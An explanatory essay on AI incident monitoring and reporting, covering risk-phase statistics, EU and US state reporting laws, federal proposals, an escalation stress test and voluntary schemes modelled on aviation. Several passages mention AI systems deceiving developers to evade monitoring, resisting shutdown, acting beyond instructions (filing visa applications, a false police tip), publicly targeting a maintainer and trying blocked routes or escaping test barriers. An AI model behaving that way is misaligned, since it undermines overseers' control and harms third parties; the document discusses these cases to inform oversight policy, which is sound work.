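In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog announced that deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated imitations of real people, was now "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tell this story as a reason to put such announcements on a better footing. (One of them, Sean McGregor, started the database.)

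They do not try to calculate the exact risk of each type of harm. They assign it to one of six phases, much as health officials described the stages of the COVID-19 pandemic without knowing the true number of infections:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a low rate relative to use.
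3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. The phase is meant to guide the response. A government might only monitor a rare harm but send investigators for one that is expanding rapidly.

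Before assigning phases, Abraham and colleagues estimate how many recent incidents have not yet reached the database, divide the incident count by a measure of use, and adjust for public attention as measured by Google searches. They then use algorithms to look for lasting changes in the corrected series, and a set of rules to assign a phase based on its level and recent trend. They applied versions of this method to driverless cars and deepfakes, each adjusted for the data available.

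### Correcting for late reports

The database contained 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. On average, they entered the database 170 days after they happened, so recent months will look safer than they were.

The correction divides the number of incidents recorded so far by the share expected to be recorded by now. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 170 days. The share recorded within t days is then 1 - e^(-t/170), which gives 41% after 90 days. If the database now holds 10 incidents that happened 90 days ago, the true number is about 10/0.41, or 24.

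The shape of the curve matters a good deal. Abraham and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which most reports arrive quickly and a few come very late, fitted their data better than an exponential one. Their fitted values (2.84 and 2.59 for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, if they measured delays in days) give quite different answers for recent events:

| Time since the events | Exponential: share recorded | Estimate from 10 records | Log-normal: share recorded | Estimate from 10 records |
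|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 62 | 59% | 17 |
| 90 days | 41% | 24 | 74% | 14 |
| 365 days | 88% | 11 | 88% | 11 |

The two curves agree after a year, when the estimate is least useful as a warning, but after a month they differ by a factor of more than three. Even if the exponential curve were exactly right, chance would still make 10 records after 90 days compatible with anything from about 15 to 38 incidents.

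Delays also vary between types of harm and over time. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day, and 98% reached the database within four months. A correction based on delays for driverless cars would badly overstate the number of recent deepfake incidents. No delay correction can account for harms that never reach the database, because it is estimated only from reports that eventually arrived.

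### Driverless cars, checked against a mandatory record

Driverless cars are a rare case in which a news-based database can be compared with a better source. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report their mileage annually. Abraham and colleagues treated the collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and applied the same phase rules to the reports and the database.

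The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.153 - 0.097)/(1 - 0.097) = 0.062. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation, so late reporting was not the main cause of the low agreement.

The comparison made some of this disagreement inevitable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rules label such months "no evidenced occurrence", while California recorded at least one collision every month. The labels matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is still poor. The two records also differ in coverage, since the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas, which had human drivers supervising them.

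In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the mandatory reports fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Over the same period, the risk score based on the database rose slightly because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage, which would have suggested to an official relying on the database that the danger was increasing.

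Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles autonomously in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, although the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Few other uses of AI have a public measure of exposure as good as miles driven.

### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the true figure

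No authority counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues needed a substitute for miles driven. They counted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents from the weighted star count, Google searches for "deepfake" and the passage of time, and treated any excess over the prediction as a sign of increased risk.

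Across 296 incidents, the algorithm found a lasting shift in March 2022. Risk then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean for 43 months, until the data ended in September 2025. Raw counts did not surge until 2023.

The algorithm found the shift in hindsight, with the whole series available, so this should not be read as a year's warning. Someone running it in spring 2022 would have had only a few months of data after the change. The date is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different half-lives for the stars, the main break fell in September 2021 or February 2022. The evidence that a shift occurred around then is stronger than the evidence for a particular month.

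The choice of exposure measure can also largely determine the result. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. But in a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk was close to average because the programs had gained so many stars. The data can't show whether each available tool was doing less harm or stars are a bad measure of how much people use deepfake tools.

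### Why the study ends with expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics should inform a panel of experts, who would then declare the phase. Their main evidence is that a reader who knows the industry can learn more from the database than an algorithm can. They set aside the Tesla cases, assumed that companies do not knowingly make their cars less safe, and looked for signs that more cars were on the road. They found three important dates in the reports: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. Without using the mileage figures, they were able to find the boundaries of what they identify as the period of greatest risk.

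The deepfake case also required judgement. The standard rules classified the years after 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no outside measure that had permanently reduced the risk.

These are sensible uses of expertise, but they are weak evidence for using expert panels. The experts were the researchers, who had also analysed the mandatory record. They did not test whether an outside panel would find the same dates, or whether two panels would agree. The stronger result is that the researchers' algorithms could not recover the official picture from press reports alone.

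### What an empty record says about catastrophes

A record with no catastrophes puts only a very loose upper limit on how often they happen. If catastrophes of some kind occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the probability of seeing none in three years is e^(-3r). This equals 5% when r is about 1, so three years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one a year. Lowering the limit to one per century by the same method would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

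Even this assumes a constant rate. Suppose instead that the risk per use is constant but use triples every year, as the estimated number of chatbot conversations about self-harm did between 2024 and 2025. If use in the three years without a catastrophe was 1, 3 and 9 units, the bound is 3 catastrophes per 13 units. Use in the fourth year would be 27 units, so the record is compatible with about six catastrophes in that year alone. New models could raise the risk further, since a record from weaker models is little evidence of what stronger ones can do.

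The bound also depends on people recognising AI's part in every such catastrophe. If they would notice it in only half of them, the bound doubles to about two a year. An empty database therefore can't show that catastrophes are unlikely, though this doesn't suggest that they are likely.

### Harms that nobody anticipated

The great advantage of reporting after harm is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. A patient, a customer or a journalist can report anything that seems to have gone wrong.

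*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) bases a proposal for AI on adverse event reporting, in which a government body collects reports of harm connected with a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, receives such reports about medicines from manufacturers, doctors and patients, without first listing the side effects it expects.

Some evidence suggests that companies' own lists of AI risks leave a lot out. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk involved in each of the 1,901 incidents they matched. In half of the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. Companies may have foreseen these harms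 without disclosing them, because the law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors. Still, a system built on such disclosures would miss many harms that outsiders recorded.

After reviewing 21 studies of US reporting systems, Gailmard and colleagues recommend two tiers of reporting. The main AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and companies that build products on the models could report less serious harms voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from punishment, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Agencies would share reports with whichever regulator had the relevant expertise, and researchers would have access to anonymised data. Officials would add to or change the list of reportable events as new harms emerged, much as California has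 updated its data breach law to cover biometric data.

The short list conflicts with the goal of catching unexpected harms. Gailmard and colleagues want it short so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones, but its drafters can include only harms they have thought of. Developers would have to report other harms through the voluntary tier, and Gailmard and colleagues also warn that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. The FDA classifies adverse events partly by whether anyone has documented them before, and a rule for AI could address the problem similarly by requiring developers to report any severe harm of a new kind.

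People also have to investigate the reports. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998, studied individual cases and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and the ordinary reporting system had missed.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that under their system, as with the databases, officials could not tell how likely a reported harm is without figures on how much people use a model. But officials can still learn from a report which figures to ask for. In the self-harm example, the AI Incident Database's two matching entries for 2024 were both about individual suicides. OpenAI did not publish its estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent until October 2025.

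## What the law requires developers to report, and when

Gailmard and colleagues proposed that the main developers be required to report a short list of severe events. The European Union and three US states have put such lists into law, although two of the state laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Nearly everything on the lists is harm that has already happened. Bills in Congress and White House demands go further, but neither had the force of law in autumn 2026.

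### Triggers, deadlines, recipients and fines

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or policing. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, so it applies to frontier developers. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the guide, the European Commission's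 enforcement starts in August 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the template for other US states. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold and the same list of reportable events. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets New York's deadlines, and an amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) sets its fines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the Illinois rules.

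| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Each member state decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
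| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
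| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; for 24-hour reports, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

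The American term is narrower. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

1. Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
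4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

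Only the fourth event on the list can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

### The clause on stolen weights

Commentators disagree about what California's SB 53 says on stolen model weights, probably because the bill defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that governs reporting, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, covers theft "that results in death or bodily injury". The definition used for whistleblower protections, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, covers theft "that results in death, bodily injury, or damage to, or loss of, property".

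If a stolen model empties bank accounts but injures nobody, the developer therefore has no duty to report under the theft clause, although the wider definition would cover the event. New York and Illinois copied the narrower reporting definition.

The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and a theft isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that thieves have its weights and plan to use them in an attack on Friday. Under the theft clause, its duty to report begins on Friday, if the attack injures someone. Most developers would presumably call the police on Monday, but these laws don't require it.

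### When the clock starts

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by keeping its internal investigation open. New York's law allows 72 hours from a formal determination "or" from a reasonable belief, and doesn't specify which counts if they fall on different days.

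Like Thailand's deadlines for reporting diseases, these rules limit notification lag but not detection lag. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company didn't notice until late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until then.

The European Code also requires follow-up. Kodama and Chen describe intermediate reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. The three state laws require much less: a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. California and New York also provide for a note on whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, as does the reporting form that Illinois must set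 up. In New York, the responsible office may add further requirements by regulation.

Little of this information will reach the public databases, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The states collect one kind of information before harm occurs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send them summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary might show a jump in a model's capabilities, but it can arrive months after the test that revealed the jump. In California, the developer may also choose another "reasonable schedule" without the state's agreement.

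The same revenue threshold applies to fines, so a smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents but pays no fine under these laws if it doesn't. For a company just over the threshold, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the AI Act.

### What Washington has asked for

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model, as CNA explained on 16 September 2026. Older rules cover some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests may not have to report it under any of these rules.

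In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for these disclosures. Courts can't enforce an announcement like this. The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published a document, but the practices it describes are voluntary.

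That document nevertheless has a broader trigger than any of the state laws. Hoefer reports that it defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. An event counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected, but not if an attacker's instructions to the model were the main cause. The visa applications seem to fit this definition but not the states' definition, since nobody was hurt and Hoefer describes no attempt by the model to deceive Anthropic.

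Congress has had at least two proposals before it. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported. According to the sponsor's announcement, in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about any of these:

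- a model that tries to evade human oversight or resists being shut down
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
- other dangers, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons

Under the bill, Commerce would have to notify leaders in Congress of the most serious reports within 48 hours. The bill would make some capability jumps reportable by themselves, which no law in force does. Commerce would decide which models the bill covers.

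Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a separate draft that combines incident reporting with independent safety audits. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, the draft's most disputed provision would override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on the final wording, this could end the state reporting duties soon after two of them begin. Each of the state laws allows a developer to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

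### Five events under these rules

The differences are easier to see with specific cases. The table applies the definitions above to five hypothetical events.

| Event | The three state laws | EU Code of Practice | AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no known harm | No | Yes, within 5 days | Yes |
| A customer gets expert help with a biological weapon; no known attack | No | No | Probably |
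| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it also leads to a serious security breach or serious harm | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model in an attack on a hospital, and one patient dies | No | Yes, within 10 days, or 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| A test shows that a new model can break into power-grid controls | No, though a quarterly summary may mention it | No | Yes |

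The state laws leave out a lot of human misuse, as the hospital row shows. The criminal directs the model in that attack, so the model is neither out of control nor acting without human oversight. On the natural reading of the definitions, the developer would not have to report the attack even if it killed 60 patients.

The problem with the European rules is that a report may not be due until weeks after the harm. If the hospital in the earlier example had been in the EU, the developer would have heard of its model's role on 15 June. The earliest deadline for its report would have been 17 June, 58 days after the attack.

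### Ten incidents put through an eight-step test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules like these would catch the incidents they are meant for. They designed eight criteria, drawing on existing AI laws and on public health, finance and other fields. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, considering at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. Each incident could be classified as "escalate" (governments need to coordinate internationally), "alert" (governments should share information) or "discard" (no international response is needed).

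The criteria apply in order:

1. AI causation: was AI a causal factor, and with what confidence?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? If so, the incident escalates whether or not harm is confirmed.
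4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assessors treat them as one.
5. Harm: has harm of a recognised type occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require more than one country?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
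8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The third criterion is based on the idea of an always-notify event, one that must be reported at once. The idea comes from the short list of diseases in the International Health Regulations.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked hacking group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
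| Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, that held 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
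| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
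| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria work reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. The criteria excluded the school shooting because AI was not part of what caused it. Yet by this account the developer had a warning before anyone died, and a detection system needs to pass on such warnings. The ricin plot also did not meet the causation requirement, so the rule on weapons could not apply. The International Health Regulations cover events of unknown cause, and an AI rule could likewise cover incidents in which AI's involvement is only suspected.

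The test has other limits. The team that designed the criteria also did the scoring, and acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The last two incidents overlap, since both draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. In the chatbot and Grok cases, the harm did not reach level 4 in any single category when the team used the scale's numerical descriptions, so the "escalate" result depended partly on the team's judgement. Because every incident was already notorious and the sample included no trivial ones, the test can suggest which serious events a rule would miss, but can't estimate how many false alarms the rule would raise.

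### Four ways to write a rule that misses incidents

Gomez and colleagues use the test to explain why the AI Act and SB 53 are likely to miss incidents. Their first explanation is that both laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, even where the developer can't see the harm. A developer may notice that its weights have been stolen, or that a model has helped someone with a weapon, but the injuries happen elsewhere, and the people who see them don't know about the theft or the model's role. Neither side has all the evidence that would make the event reportable.

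They would require reports before harm under three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They say the deception clause is the only trigger now in operation that doesn't require harm. That is true of SB 53 and nearly true of the AI Act itself, where a breach of fundamental rights is a partial exception, but it overlooks the Code's five-day rule for stolen weights. On the other hand, they quote the whistleblower version of SB 53's theft clause, which includes property damage, so the gap in California's reporting duty is larger than they describe.

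A rule can also fail because it judges each incident alone. At its peak, Grok's image feature produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-level scale, while the whole series might score 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs computer failures at banks and other financial firms, has such a rule. Firms must combine related incidents that have the same root cause. DORA's thresholds, as Gomez and colleagues give them, are also much lower than California's:

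| Measure | DORA | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | More than €100,000 | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Duration | More than 24 hours | None |
| Geography | Two or more member states | None |
| Related incidents | Combined if they share a root cause | No rule |

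Suppose that one flaw in a model lets criminals break into 12 companies and exposes 10,000 customers at each. Each break-in affects far fewer than 100,000 people, but together they affect 120,000. A rule like DORA's would treat the break-ins as one large incident, while California's would treat them as 12 small ones, none of them reportable.

DORA's figures also help with the third weakness, thresholds that nobody can apply. To decide whether an incident has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to list all those obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. California's numbers are clear, but so high that they exclude serious events. A bank can check DORA's numbers against its own records within hours. A developer usually can't count the victims of a crime committed with its model, so it would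 need different measures, such as the number of accounts involved or how long a safeguard was down. DORA's thresholds mostly measure effects that have already begun, so copying them would do little to get thefts of model weights reported.

The last weakness concerns continuous harm. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health crisis. Treating this as a reportable event would make a report due every week indefinitely, but excluding it would leave out one of the most widespread harms on record. Gomez and colleagues propose adapting the method of banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then have developers measure them continuously, and finally set the level or rate of change that triggers a report.

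For example, 500,000 users is 0.07% of about 714 million. If the tolerance were 0.08% and the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.09%, about 143,000 more people a week would be affected and the developer would have to report the increase. The proposal depends on an accurate baseline. At present each developer defines and measures these harms in its own way, and a developer allowed to choose its own baseline can set it too high.

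### Should developers have to report before harm?

Gomez and colleagues' main argument for mandatory reporting is that developers have nearly all the early evidence and the least reason to share it. Critics can still object that triggers requiring reports before harm occurs would be vague, produce too many reports and expose honest companies to lawsuits.

Some triggers in the AI Incident Reporting Act, as its sponsor describes it, are vague enough to be hard to apply. A coding agent that hits a blocked command and tries another route might be "evading human oversight" or just doing its job. But triggers based on harm can also be vague, as the clause on fundamental rights shows, and some events before harm are definite. For example, a developer can usually establish that somebody has copied its weights. For less definite events, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an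 international response?*, suggest agreeing on proxy measures before an incident occurs and testing them on past cases. The bill would have Commerce set its reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and researchers, which could serve the same purpose.

The number of reports depends on which events developers must report. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a week and try to get around a restriction in one of every 100,000. Reporting every attempt would produce 100 reports a week from one company, most of them minor. Thefts of frontier weights should be so rare that reporting every one would take little work. It therefore makes sense to require immediate reports of a few kinds of verified events, such as stolen weights, actual help with a weapon or a confirmed loss of control, and periodic summaries of the rest. SB 53 limits the number of reports differently,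 by excluding deception in tests designed to provoke it. This spares regulators many expected results, but the first evidence of a new ability to deceive is likely to appear in such tests.

Liability is the hardest of the three to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The states' confidentiality rules protect only against public-records requests to the agency and don't stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own documents. In Illinois the report also goes straight to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer for penalties.

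Low fines give companies even less reason to report. Suppose that reporting an incident would add $20 million to a company's expected legal costs. If the maximum fine for not reporting is $1 million, staying silent is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. If the maximum is instead 3% of turnover, a company with $10 billion in annual turnover risks a $300 million fine, and reporting is cheaper if the chance of being discovered and fined the full amount exceeds about 7%. Silence is riskier in practice than in this example, because courts and customers tend to punish a cover-up. A legislature could raise the fines, or it could make reporting less costly by barring the use of the report itself as evidence while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. The second approach gives up some accountability, but it also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

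## Voluntary reporting and near misses

Many events that the laws leave out are near misses, such as when an agent gets past most of the barriers around its test environment before the last one stops it. Outsiders rarely see these events, so governments depend on developers and their staff to report them voluntarily. American aviation has run a voluntary reporting scheme for about 50 years, and it relies on protecting the people who report.

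### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

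The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or member of a cabin crew describes to NASA what went wrong, and gives contact details on a separate part of the form.
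2. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. NASA returns the contact details to the reporter with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove names and blur dates and other identifying details.
4. The report goes into a public database. NASA also describes selected cases in a monthly newsletter for people who work in aviation.

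The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it also waives the fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these, with names, to accident investigators or prosecutors.

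ASRS has received more than two million reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls it the gold standard of voluntary reporting and credits both the protection and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But a similar system for railways, also run by NASA, did poorly. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

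AI developers may be as hard to recruit as railways. They compete fiercely and guard technical details that an investigator would need. Their staff also have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes. The ASRS waiver protects pilots from having their licences suspended, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to worry about an employer's reaction or a lawsuit, and NASA's promise would not help with either.

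### Seven choices and nine industries

ASRS is one of many possible designs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* breaks the design of a reporting scheme into seven choices and compares American practice in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options | Lesson from the nine industries |
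|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | One scheme rarely does both, because fear of punishment discourages reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Several channels find more than one |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most schemes don't cover both safety and rights |
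| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, situations in which a hazard meets the outside world, near misses, or harm | Near misses far outnumber serious harms |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandates usually cover severe harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals often need protection from reprisals |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, publishing it, auditing, or regulatory action | A report teaches little unless someone investigates it |

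ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous. NASA knows who the reporter is until the analysts have finished, so they can ask follow-up questions, which they couldn't do with an anonymous report.

It matters who reports, because witnesses know different things. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. The public tends to complain to the business it dealt with directly. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Someone harmed by a chatbot in a banking app will probably complain to the bank, and the model's developer won't hear about it unless the bank passes the complaint on.

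Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. A hospital that studied only the major harms would have few cases to learn from. But a near miss is useful as a warning only if it has the same cause as the harm to be prevented. The United crew made the same mistake that later killed TWA's passengers. Frequent reports of agents trying blocked websites could help a developer contain its agents, but would reveal little about who is seeking help with a biological weapon.

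The comparison covers only American schemes and does not weigh their costs against their benefits, so it shows which designs people have found workable but can't establish that an AI scheme would be worth its cost.

### How much goes unreported

Medicine has the best measurements of how much voluntary schemes miss. In many countries, doctors can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national authority. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared such reports with other evidence, such as patients' records. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94% across the studies, and 85% for specific combinations of a drug and a serious side effect.

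The scheme picks up a median of 6% of real cases, so each report represents about 17 of them. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of cases went unreported. A hundred reports could therefore represent about 560 cases or 5,000, and an official who has only the reports can't tell which.

Fear is only one reason that incidents go unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had failed to enter 86% of harmful events in their own hospitals' reporting systems. For most events, staff had not thought that what happened was reportable. Legal protection won't help in such cases, but training and a clear list of examples might. Still, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports.

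### When reporting pays

A simple calculation shows what protection can do for a firm that knows about an incident and is deciding whether to report it. Suppose that reporting costs 2 units, in legal fees, bad press and customers' distrust. Concealment costs nothing if it succeeds and 10 units if someone exposes it. If the firm thinks the probability of exposure is p, silence costs 10p on average. Reporting is cheaper when

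10p > 2, or p > 20%.

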